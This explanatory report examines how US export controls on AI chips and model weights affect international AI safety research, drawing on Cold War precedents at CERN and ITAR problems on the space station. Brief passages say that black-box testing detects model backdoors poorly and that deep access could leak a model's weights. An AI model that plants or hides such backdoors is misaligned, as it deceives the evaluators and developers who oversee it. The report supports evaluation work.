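# Can joint AI safety research survive export controls on chips and model weights?

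## What do export controls restrict, and what does joint AI safety research need?

Export controls are laws that require government permission to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or people. Until 1994, Western states coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to named AI models for the first time. These laws now affect researchers in different countries who want to work together on AI safety, the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it.

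Suppose that a British, an American and a Chinese researcher, based in London, Boston and Beijing, want to test whether a new American model can help an attacker break into a power grid. They need the model, something to run it on, and a way to tell one another what they find. Depending on how they set up the work, as many as four things cross a border:

- Chips, or computing time on them. The team can ship processors to London or Beijing, or rent processors that stay in a data center and use them over the internet.
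- Model weights, the numbers a trained AI model consists of. Whoever holds them can run, alter and copy the model, and the developer has no practical way of getting them back.
- Model access. The weights stay on the developer's servers while the researchers send inputs and read outputs or, in rarer arrangements, look at the computations in between.
- Findings, meaning test questions, code and results, and also the know-how that people pass on in conversation.

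If the American runs every test in Boston and the other two help design the questions, only the findings have to be sent abroad. If the three want to study the model's internals in Beijing on their own machines, they need the weights and computing power there.

### The questions an exporter has to answer

Each of the three researchers is subject to their own country's export law. American law matters most here because American companies design the leading AI chips and develop the strongest models. It has two main sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology with possible military uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods and know-how. Commercial AI chips and models come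 under the EAR.

BIS's *Part 732* sets out the steps an exporter should follow. The exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. Published information is not, and neither are the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. If the item is subject to the rules, the exporter finds it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, covers instruments that measure gravity, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then looks up those reasons for the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X there means that the shipment needs a license, which BIS grants or refuses case by case.

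After checking the item and the destination, the exporter checks the recipient and the use. These two checks apply even to goods that are not on the list, which BIS classifies as EAR99. Ordinary software that an American can normally send to China without a license may need one if the recipient is an institute that BIS has singled out, or if the recipient will use it in a missile program. The exporter looks for a license exception, a standing permission for certain kinds of transaction, only after these checks. Exceptions mostly help with requirements that arise from the item and the destination, and BIS notes that they are generally unavailable when the requirement arises from the recipient or the use.

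### What counts as an export

BIS's *Part 734* first defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes emailing a file abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also there. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. Technology here means the information that people need to develop, produce or use an item, and someone can release it by talking or by letting another person inspect an item. If the Chinese researcher visits Boston and the American explains a controlled chip design at a whiteboard, the American has exported the design to China.

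According to the University of Pittsburgh's compliance page *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States may operate EAR-controlled equipment without a license, but giving that person the technology or source code behind it may require one. U.S. permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

The EAR and ITAR also treat nationality differently. Suppose the British researcher grew up in Shanghai as a Chinese citizen and later became British. Under the EAR, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so a release to this researcher is an export to Britain. Under ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets out, the release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, which here includes China.

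An item of US origin also stays subject to the EAR wherever it is, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport". If the London researcher forwards controlled software to Beijing, that is a reexport, even though no American is involved. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in London is a "deemed reexport". BIS relaxes this rule for nationals of Country Group A:5, a set of trusted states that includes Britain. A foreign lab with permission to hold the technology may share it with a regular employee who is a national only of those states, if the sharing takes place in one of them or in the United States.

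A lab that buys non-American equipment may still face US export controls. A foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. For some products, any amount is enough. The EAR also covers some goods made with American technology or production equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

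Sending an unclassified file abroad is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But giving a foreign colleague the key requires the same permission as giving them the contents.

### Letters, lists and sanctions

BIS can impose a license requirement without writing a general rule. It can send an "is-informed letter" telling one company or university that it now needs a license for a specified item, recipient or destination. According to BIS (2024) guidance to exporters, the letter states what it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply. A recipient who ignores it faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach. A competitor with a similar product is not bound unless it receives its own letter. The June 2026 order that barred all foreign nationals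 from two of the American developer Anthropic's models for eighteen days also bound a single company (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). This is awkward for foreign partners, who cannot find such requirements in the published regulations.

BIS's public *Entity List* names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds a party when it has reason to believe that the party is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone who wants to send a listed party the items specified in its entry needs a license, and BIS allows almost no exceptions.

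An Entity List designation restricts items, however, and does not by itself forbid contact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes among its contributors an employee of Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2019, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. People from a listed organization can discuss research priorities with Americans, but the Americans cannot share controlled technology in those discussions without a license, because speech can be an export too.

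The Treasury Department administers financial sanctions separately from export controls. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control can block a person or organization, which bars Americans from paying them, contracting with them or providing services to them, even if no controlled item changes hands. A funder in Boston could not give a research grant to a blocked institute in Beijing, but export law would not stop it from funding one that is only on the Entity List. BIS (2024) issued a rule that sets export requirements for people on the Treasury's sanctions list, so a project has to check both sets of rules.

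### How far into a model researchers can see

Model access varies the most of the four things that may cross a border. Query access lets a researcher send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internals. Internal access lets a researcher read or change the model's weights and intermediate computations. Professional model testers use a finer scale, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

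Black-box access lets evaluators query the model. The developer can give them more than a paying customer gets by switching off the safety filters or supplying a version it never trained to refuse. With grey-box access, evaluators can also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them see the activations, which are the values the model computes as it works, and the gradients, which show how changing the weights would alter the result.

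Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find problems that those with shallower access miss. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. But they also warn that an outsider who sees word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, and that white-box access could, in the worst case, let someone reconstruct the weights.

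Still, a developer can give evaluators internal access without handing over the weights. It can provide an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite the evaluators to its offices. This may be especially useful for a team that spans three countries, because the team can study a model without possessing it.

Developers rarely offer it, for reasons that may have nothing to do with export law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. It also classes access to the model's written-out reasoning as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box, so partners who agree on "grey-box testing" may have different levels of access in mind.

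Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights without the developer's approval, so all three researchers have full internal access if they have the chips to run the model. But these models are seldom the most capable. Bengio and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

### Four kinds of joint work

Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. They may combine standard question sets, expert probing and a review of the developer's own methods. Evaluators need at least to query the model, and preferably deeper access, and the partners have to exchange findings. The developer usually runs the model, so the evaluators may need few chips of their own. The findings can be sensitive, because if a test shows that a model can attack a power grid, the results also describe an attack.

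Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model behaves as it does by examining what happens inside it. Query access is of little use for this. They need either internal access through the developer's interface or the weights and enough computing power to run them.

Shared benchmarks are standardized tests that partners build together and apply in the same way to different models, so that they can compare the scores. Bengio and colleagues mention one that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human professional. They also want safety tests in many languages, which no single country is well placed to develop. Of the four kinds of work, this one requires the least sharing, because each partner can run the benchmark on its own models and chips and exchange only the questions, code and scores.

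Verification research develops ways to check whether claims about an AI system are true and whether promises about its development are kept. (Engineers also use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a system meets its specification.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from earlier work to distinguish verification from evaluation: finding out what data a developer trained a model on is an assessment, while confirming that the developer used a particular dataset is verification.

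Verification research has different needs for different mechanisms. Partners can share the mathematics of a proof as findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers more than twenty mechanisms, including one that uses analog sensors on AI chips to account for the computing a data center does. To develop a mechanism like this, partners need chips to experiment on and probably detailed knowledge of how they work, which may itself be controlled technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often substitute for tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors would then travel to the chips, so the chips would not need to cross a border.

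### Allies, third countries and rivals

The choice of partner matters as much as what the project needs. The Country Chart in American export law sorts destinations by many separate reasons for control, not simply into friends and rivals, but three groups are useful. Allies are states such as Britain that the United States treats favorably under many of its rules. The US and British institutes have tested models together, and Bucknall and colleagues use this as their example of true collaboration, meaning a joint activity rather than a declaration that governments sign and then pursue separately.

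Rivals here are the states in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China and Russia. Academics already cooperate with them fairly often. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has remained so, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the worry is that joint work could speed up dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone the chance to plant a backdoor. But Bengio and colleagues argue that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", and compare it to how Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for the same customers.

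Third countries fall between the two, and the rules for them can change quickly. Singapore hosted the May 2026 meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus, where people from American, British and Chinese institutions worked on a shared research agenda. Six months later, BIS began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted from there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

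The groups classify countries, but one laboratory can employ people of several nationalities. A project between Boston and London is cooperation between allies, yet someone on the London team may hold only a Chinese passport. If that person's work involves controlled technology, the American partner has to answer the questions for China as well.

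## How did CERN work with Soviet physicists under the Cold War technology embargo?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in Geneva in 1954. Most of them also took part in the embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, but in 1967 CERN agreed to build equipment for a Soviet accelerator that was about to become the most powerful in the world. CERN's Soviet agreements are a closer precedent for joint work between rivals under export controls than its pooled research, which proposals for a "CERN for AI" take as their model.

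### How COCOM worked

COCOM started work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. West Germany, Canada, Japan and others joined over the next three years. COCOM had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that the members had ever put their understanding in writing.

COCOM's members kept three lists: munitions, nuclear materials and equipment, and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which included computers. A member needed an exception to sell any quantity of some goods on this list to a Communist country. It could sell others up to a set quantity. It could sell the rest without asking, as long as it tracked how the buyer used them and told COCOM about the sale.

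A firm that wanted an exception to the embargo applied to its own government, which took the request to COCOM's weekly meeting in Paris, where every member had to agree. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, of which the United States had objected to 30. Computers made up 63 percent of the value of the exceptions they approved that year. Delay was a bigger problem than refusal. COCOM's procedures allowed 18 days for a decision, but the American review went through several departments and often took much longer.

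COCOM could not enforce its decisions. Each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. A government could also declare a national interest and go ahead with a sale the others had refused, which happened about a dozen times in 30 years. Some governments checked exports poorly. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes how a Japanese and a Norwegian company helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines in the early 1980s by supplying computer controls for machine tools. Norway's trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's had registered them as older models that the embargo did not cover.

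According to Galeev and Sastry, the United States was also the only one of COCOM's 17 members to control reexports. Sending a British computer with American parts to Moscow therefore required Washington's permission, even if British law allowed the sale.

European governments suspected that American companies benefited from this. In 1969 John Wall, chairman of the British computer maker ICL, came back from Moscow hoping for orders of £50 million to £100 million across Eastern Europe. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) recounts from British archives that Wall asked his government to press Washington for licenses without revealing how much was at stake, because he feared that the American company IBM would otherwise lobby against him. Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed.

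But Washington had reasons to compromise. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* summarizes a talk in which the historian Frank Cain argued that the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to keep it engaged with COCOM, while strictly controlling sales of the faster ones. Britain stayed, without much enthusiasm. One British diplomat in Paris wondered whether COCOM was "a kind of bureaucratic coelacanth kept alive by the Americans", a reference to the fish that scientists had long thought extinct.

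### The Serpukhov agreement

CERN's cooperation with Soviet physicists began with visits. In 1955 a Soviet delegation informally proposed joining CERN, but CERN's scientists rejected the idea. The Soviet Union and ten other socialist states then founded their own international laboratory in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. Dubna's first three long-term visitors to CERN arrived in July 1960 and stayed for six months. Two continued theoretical work they had begun at home, and the third helped run an accelerator.

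By the mid-1960s, each side had something the other wanted. The Soviet Institute for High Energy Physics near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, was building an accelerator that reached a record energy of 76 GeV (billion electron volts) in October 1967. CERN's largest machine reached 28 GeV, but CERN had newer instruments. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025) reports that Serpukhov's deputy director was particularly interested in a particle separator that CERN had introduced only a month earlier.

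The two laboratories' directors first discussed working together in the summer of 1964, during a trip on the Volga. Three years of negotiation followed, and on July 4, 1967, CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet State Committee for atomic energy, which controlled the Serpukhov institute. Lock (1975), in *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975*, sets out the terms. CERN would design, build, test, install and start up two systems:

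- A fast ejection system, which takes the proton beam out of the accelerator ring and directs it at an external target.
- A radio-frequency separator, which picks out one kind of particle, the kaon, from the many that the collisions produce.

In return, joint teams from CERN, its member states and the Soviet Union could carry out experiments with electronic detectors at the accelerator and analyze film from its bubble chambers, tanks of liquid where particles leave visible trails. Lock mentions no fixed allotment of hours. A committee of six scientists from each side supervised the program, meeting alternately in Geneva and at Serpukhov. The collaboration was to last five years from when CERN's equipment first worked satisfactorily, but the joint work started immediately.

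Equipment for the first experiment left Geneva in July 1968. Most of it flew back a year later, and the same aircraft returned to the Soviet Union with instruments for the second experiment. CERN sent the ejection system and separator in stages during 1970 and 1971, mostly by road, and the whole system first ran in May and June 1972. Lock does not record who legally owned the equipment. Unlike most of the first experiment's instruments, the ejection system and separator stayed at Serpukhov, and Lock still called them "the CERN equipment" in 1975.

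Some Soviet engineers worked on the equipment at CERN. Bernard Gregory, CERN's director-general, argued in 1970 that they had to be there to understand how to operate it. Many CERN engineers and technicians then went to Serpukhov to help install it. At one point about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, were living there.

COCOM governments worried about this kind of teaching. *Swimming with the coelacanth* quotes a 1966 British notice that warned manufacturers, in bold type, not to reveal know-how about embargoed equipment to Communist countries. It singled out the risk from visiting technicians and students. But the notice applied to British manufacturers, and CERN was in Switzerland, which had stayed out of COCOM.

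The work produced good physics. Physicists had expected the probability of certain collisions to level off at high energies, but the joint team found that it rose by a few percent for positive kaons hitting protons. According to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003), experiments at CERN and in the United States later showed that this "Serpukhov effect" applied to all particles of that family.

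American physicists wanted the same access but had to wait longer for it. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on strict reciprocity, with equivalent specialists and equipment going each way, and classified areas in American laboratories made visits harder. The two countries did not sign a comparable agreement until November 1970. Under it, each would send the other seven scientists. Hof and colleagues attribute CERN's head start partly to its being more flexible. CERN had also accepted unequal terms, paying for expensive equipment before it could be sure of the scientific return.

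By 1975 CERN was building a 400 GeV accelerator of its own, and Soviet physicists wanted to use it. CERN now asked for a financial contribution. A new protocol allowed joint experiments with Soviet institutes on CERN's machines, but for the time being only one electronics experiment at a time. Scientists from Dubna could propose joint experiments without a formal agreement. Lock wrote that this was presumably because both laboratories were international organizations.

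### Getting the equipment across the border

CERN needed export licenses for all this equipment. Being in Switzerland helped, because Swiss officials interpreted their own rules generously and let CERN declare for itself what it was sending to Soviet laboratories. For one shipment to Dubna, CERN argued that it had added so much value through assembly and development that the foreign parts were only a small share of the total. The Swiss representative concluded that a license should be readily available. The EAR's 25 percent threshold for American content is based on a similar idea.

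CERN's managers sorted the equipment for Serpukhov into Swiss goods, foreign goods that had entered Switzerland freely, and foreign goods that had arrived with restrictions. They had to discuss 22 commercially made components from six countries. CERN asked the European governments and the US Commerce Department for permission. The Europeans agreed, but Hof and colleagues found in the archives that the Americans blocked a laser and some similar equipment, so staff at Serpukhov had to find replacements.

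This is the clearest documented case of export law stopping CERN from sending something to a Soviet partner. The project lost some components, but the agreement was not threatened. However, few American parts were involved, and the most important item, the accelerator, was already in the Soviet Union. A project that depended mainly on American equipment would have been much more exposed to export controls.

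### Computers for Soviet physics

Computers were such a case. Serpukhov had a Soviet computer, the BESM-6, and an IBM 1800 whose sale COCOM had specially authorized. ICL wanted to sell the institute two of its 1906A computers, each linked to a smaller machine, with 60 teleprinters as terminals. Together, all these machines would have had slightly less processing power than CERN's own computer.

The 1906As contained American components, and in 1970 the United States vetoed the sale. Prime Minister Edward Heath, Wilson's successor, raised the veto with President Richard Nixon on a visit to the United States that December. He later reminded Nixon of the president's own remark that such a sale mattered much more to the smaller British economy. Heath told Parliament in July 1971 that the Americans had withdrawn their objection. According to Hansard (1971), the two machines were worth more than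 £5 million, and the contract would include conditions to ensure the institute used them "solely for peaceful purposes".

*Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that, in return for Washington's permission for the one sale to a physics institute, Britain also had to support continued tight controls on computers and computer technology in COCOM's next review of its lists.

Heath did not tell Parliament what the conditions would be. American policy from a few years later shows how such conditions worked. The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) reproduces a presidential decision that raised the limit for a simplified approval procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second of processing speed. To use this procedure, a seller had to meet three conditions:

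- The Communist buyer or user signed a statement promising peaceful use, access to the computer facility and a report of any significant change.
- Representatives of the seller visited the computer every month, or every quarter if it was less powerful, to check that it was still in the same place and doing the approved work.
- The seller reported on these visits to its government.

More powerful machines needed individual review, and the United States would approve them only for demonstrably peaceful applications. These rules came after the Serpukhov sale, so they are not evidence of what ICL's contract contained. But they offered a practical alternative to refusing a sale, since the buyer got the computer and the seller's staff kept checking what it was used for. A monthly visit could reveal that someone had moved a large mainframe, though it would have been less reliable for determining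 what every program on it had calculated.

### Controlling who could use a supercomputer

In the 1980s the United States began to restrict the use of supercomputers as well as their sale. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of once-secret memoranda, records an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made them. Both countries would sell supercomputers abroad only if the buyer denied access to nationals of countries under COCOM's embargo, including China. A Soviet physicist visiting a West European laboratory could be barred from using a machine it had bought legally. The agreement is the closest Cold War counterpart to today's US rule on remote use of AI chips, because it restricted who could use a machine even if the machine stayed in place.

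The memoranda do not mention CERN or explain how the clause would apply at an international laboratory, so they do not show that CERN turned Soviet visitors away from its computers. They describe the argument over what to do in the United States, where universities had no such rule. Scientists from the embargoed countries had already used hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, which some officials thought was enough for significant military work.

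The officials considered three policies for university and private computers: a ban, a ban with government-approved exceptions, and indirect access, in which the computer center would screen a visitor's programs before running them. They broadly agreed that visitors were unlikely to attempt military work if they expected monitoring, which favored indirect access. But indirect access would have required the centers' managers to act as inspectors, and Washington would have found it hard to demand a complete ban from foreign buyers while allowing exceptions at home.

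In 1985, the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, tried to put a restriction on Soviet and Chinese researchers into its contracts for new supercomputer centers. University administrators refused to sign, and the foundation settled for a promise that the centers would follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. It also told the other agencies that securing every remote terminal was impractical because there were so many.

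### Openness and intellectual property

CERN's founding convention of 1953 forbids it to work for military requirements and commits it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. This made cooperation with the Soviet Union easier, because the partners did not have to negotiate over who could see the findings. But the convention did not exempt instruments from the embargo. CERN still needed permission to send a laser to Serpukhov, even though the experiments there were civilian and their results were open.

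CERN was also willing to share know-how. The 1967 agreement provided for visits, exchanges of data and joint technical studies, and mixed teams built and tested the separator so that Soviet specialists could learn the methods behind it. In 1993 CERN gave away a very valuable invention of its own when it put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain. Such openness suited a laboratory whose main product was knowledge about particles, but it would be a poor general rule for AI safety research, where some findings also describe an attack.

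### The break with Russia

Neither the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 nor COCOM stopped the exchanges. Cooperation grew after the Cold War, and Russian institutes helped build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator today. The cooperation ended because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The CERN Council, where member states vote, condemned the invasion of Ukraine within days, suspended Russia's observer status and banned new projects with Russian institutions. In June 2022 it decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republishes an investigation by the science news outlet T-invariant, researchers from Russian institutes who already held CERN passes could keep working until November 30, 2024, but CERN would issue no new passes. On December 15, 2023, the Council voted to terminate the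 cooperation agreements with both countries, with Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland reportedly abstaining on Russia. The Russian agreement ended on November 30, 2024, and Hof and colleagues still described both countries as excluded in 2025.

The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, had imposed no sanctions on Russia over the war, although Hof and colleagues write that the exclusion followed UN sanctions. The CERN Council promised to observe the international sanctions that other governments had adopted, and these may have made some joint work impossible anyway. But ending the agreements was still a political choice by the member states, as the treatment of Dubna shows.

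In March 2022 CERN suspended Dubna's observer status, canceled their joint conferences and barred each side's scientists from the other's committees. But Dubna is formally an intergovernmental organization, and the Council decided its case separately. According to T-invariant, 13 of the 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end the agreement, short of the two-thirds majority they needed. The agreement and the 2022 restrictions both stayed in place. Dubna scientists whose affiliation predated the invasion could keep working at the collider, but CERN issued no new passes.

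Before that vote, Ukraine's representative, Borys Grynyov, had warned that Dubna was a "backdoor" through which Russian spies could reach the latest science. CERN's press office replied that the laboratory was peaceful and transparent. That answers only part of his objection, because although anyone, including Russia, can read published results, visitors also learn techniques that never appear in a paper. Gregory had wanted Soviet engineers in Geneva for that reason.

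Russian officials also narrowed the remaining route. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research center, called the return of its physicists from CERN a "gift". He has forbidden staff at the institute and its affiliates from taking a Dubna affiliation to continue working at CERN. Meduza reports that most of these affiliates employ specialists in topics related to CERN's work.

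## How did the space station partners work under US arms export rules?

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states began assembling in 1998. It depended on American companies far more than CERN's Soviet projects had. NASA was responsible for making all the partners' hardware work together and relied on contractors for much of this work. The contractors' engineers often needed permission under ITAR, the US arms export rules, before they could help the partners.

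### What the partners agreed

Fifteen governments signed the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* in January 1998. It followed a similar agreement made in 1988, before Russia joined. The European states count as one partner and act through the European Space Agency (ESA).

Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. The partners also own their modules and run their own programs, while the United States leads on overall management and safety requirements. Russia could therefore add a module to the station without giving up ownership of it.

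Article 21 extends this idea to patents. An invention made in a station module counts as made in the country that registered that module. If a Canadian astronaut invents something in Japan's Kibo laboratory, patent law treats it as made in Japan. For a European module, any of the European partner states may treat the invention as made on its own territory. This rule determines which country's law applies. It does not determine who owns the invention, and a partner does not get the results of research just because it owns the module where the work was done.

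Article 21 also limits national laws that restrict patent applications abroad to keep sensitive inventions secret. A partner may not use such a law to stop a foreign inventor who worked in its module from applying in another partner state, as long as that state can also keep sensitive applications secret.

Article 19 requires the space agencies to transfer the data and goods that both sides to an exchange consider necessary for their work on the station. Data about safety, and about how the parts connect and work together, should normally pass without restrictions. If sharing this information requires detailed design or manufacturing data, the supplying agency can mark that data as export-controlled. The mark can limit the data to station work and forbid the receiving agency to share it beyond its own contractors without written permission. Agencies can also mark trade secrets and classified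 data. The receiving government must enforce these conditions, which still apply to the data it holds if it leaves the partnership.

Article 19 does not require any government to break its own export laws, and it covers only transfers between governments and their space agencies. For exchanges between companies, the partners promised only to use their best efforts to handle requests quickly, and national law applied in full. This became a serious problem because many of the people running NASA's part of the station worked for contractors.

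### Which rules covered which hardware

The station itself came under the more lenient EAR, in entry 9A004. In *SMEX Pre-Proposal Conference*, NASA's export administrator, Geisz (2007), told scientists planning small missions that the station was the only spacecraft the United States did not class as a "defense article". The Space Shuttle and scientific instruments designed for spacecraft were both defense articles.

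Hardware attached to the station seems to have fallen under the EAR, and the ships that served it under ITAR. A self-described former export official at Boeing, the station's lead contractor, wrote in a reader's comment on Export Law Blog's *NASA Reveals Purported Solution to Its ITAR Problems* that the State Department counted only attached hardware as part of the station. For that hardware, the commenter said, Boeing could use a standing EAR exception for cooperation with governments to send equipment and operating information to European contractors. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the blog's description of Europe's new cargo ship as a defense article under ITAR.

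A 1998 law put satellites and related items under ITAR and removed the president's power to transfer them to the Commerce Department. They became the only goods with both civilian and military uses that Congress required the government to control as arms. Congress returned that power in January 2013, and in November 2014 most civilian satellites moved to a new entry on the Commerce Department's control list, 9A515, while the space station stayed in 9A004.

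The Commerce Department relaxed its space export rules again in October 2024. The American Institute of Physics reported that companies could send certain spacecraft components without a license to most EU and NATO countries and to other allies such as Japan. A NASA export official said this would help with "more traditional partners".

### What engineers could discuss

ITAR allowed engineers to talk about general scientific principles, published information and what a spacecraft broadly does. But an American company that wanted to help a foreign partner with a defense article first needed a technical assistance agreement, or TAA. The company drafted the agreement, and then the State Department had to approve it and the partner had to sign it. According to Geisz, the company needed a TAA even if the help consisted entirely of public information, which the EAR do not control.

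The State Department could also attach conditions to a TAA, and Geisz listed three kinds that caused trouble for NASA. Some limited how engineers could work with partners to find out why equipment had failed, some restricted people who were citizens of another country or of more than one, and some required non-disclosure agreements. The first kind is the most worrying for safety, because partners need to speak most freely when equipment malfunctions.

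In spring 2007 SpaceNews interviewed André Farand, an export control specialist at ESA, about how technical assistance agreements (TAAs) worked in practice. There was no standard form, and companies each wrote their own, often very cautiously. Violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Some TAAs covered only Germany, Italy or the Netherlands, where ESA's station staff worked, and not all 17 ESA member states. Read literally, these TAAs barred the station staff from talking to ESA's headquarters in Paris or to a Spanish colleague. Some ESA contractors signed TAAs and then found that they could not talk to ESA.

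Changing a technical assistance agreement (TAA) could take months, even just to correct an address or add a firm, because both the State and Defense Departments had to review the change.

ESA had avoided most of this for 15 years. NASA's civil servants could share data under exemptions for government agencies, and ESA considered such transfers covered by the station agreement. Then in 2004, American companies asked ESA to sign technical assistance agreements (TAAs) for its Columbus laboratory. ESA thought the TAAs were redundant and objected that some would override the immunity from certain US laws that it has as an international organization. The delays came partly from ITAR and partly from ESA's refusal to accept the companies' terms.

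### Europe's cargo ship

The problem became urgent with ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed 20-ton cargo ship due to first fly in 2007. It would steer itself to the station and dock with the Russian segment. ESA's controllers in Toulouse had to work closely with Russian controllers in Moscow and American controllers in Houston.

Contractors would normally have done most of the American troubleshooting, but without signed TAAs they could not join the necessary technical discussions with the Europeans. In December 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to ask for relief. He had received no reply by early April.

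*Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission* (Berger, 2007) reported that NASA had begun training its own civil servants to work alongside contractors and help if something went wrong. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, said the partners had won some freedom to exchange data when the program began, but the restrictions had since "crept back". He told SpaceNews that NASA could get by with civil servants alone, but their support would be "less than desired".

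Export Law Blog doubted that this workaround was legal and argued that no exemption allowed civil servants to export technical data. But Geisz's list of commonly used ITAR exemptions includes exports by a US government agency and data exports that an agency directs. The contractors had difficulty because they were providing assistance as well as data, and ITAR had almost no exemptions for assistance.

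### The 2007 safety warning

Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent review of anything that could destroy the station, harm its crew or force them to abandon it. The task force, chaired by former station manager Tommy Holloway, reported in February 2007. The executive summary of the *Final Report of the International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force* (SpaceRef, 2007) called the ITAR restrictions "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operations" of the station.

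According to the task force, contractors made up most of the operations workforce and had much of the expertise, but ITAR severely hampered their ability to exchange and discuss technical data with the partners. The task force also blamed the partners' objections to signing TAAs.

The ATV's first flight made this more dangerous. The task force found that most safety problems on the station left time to switch to a backup or make repairs, but a collision with a visiting ship was one of the few exceptions. According to SpaceNews, the full report noted that the ATV would dock with a crewed station without a test flight first. In two recent attempts at automated rendezvous, a Japanese satellite had needed a month of troubleshooting in orbit and a NASA spacecraft had hit its target. Under a plan the task force called "ambitious", three control centers working in different languages would have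 to cooperate while export rules limited what their staff could say.

A report recommended that the State Department immediately exempt NASA's contractors from ITAR so that they could deal directly with the partners and their companies. The report set a deadline of summer 2007. NASA held a separate safety review of the ATV in January. In *Report recommends that NASA be exempt from ITAR*, ESA told Flight International that the review had been successful. NASA said, however, that several engineering and scheduling tasks remained.

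Gerstenmaier warned Congress in July 2007 that if the ATV failed as it approached the station, NASA would need to discuss the failure with its partners to prevent a collision. His testimony and NASA's later written answers are in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA's Space Shuttle and International Space Station Programs* (2008). NASA had discussed ITAR problems with the State Department for more than seven years. It now wanted a narrow exemption that would let it authorize its contractors' exports and report them to the State Department, modeled on one the Defense Department used for foreign military sales.

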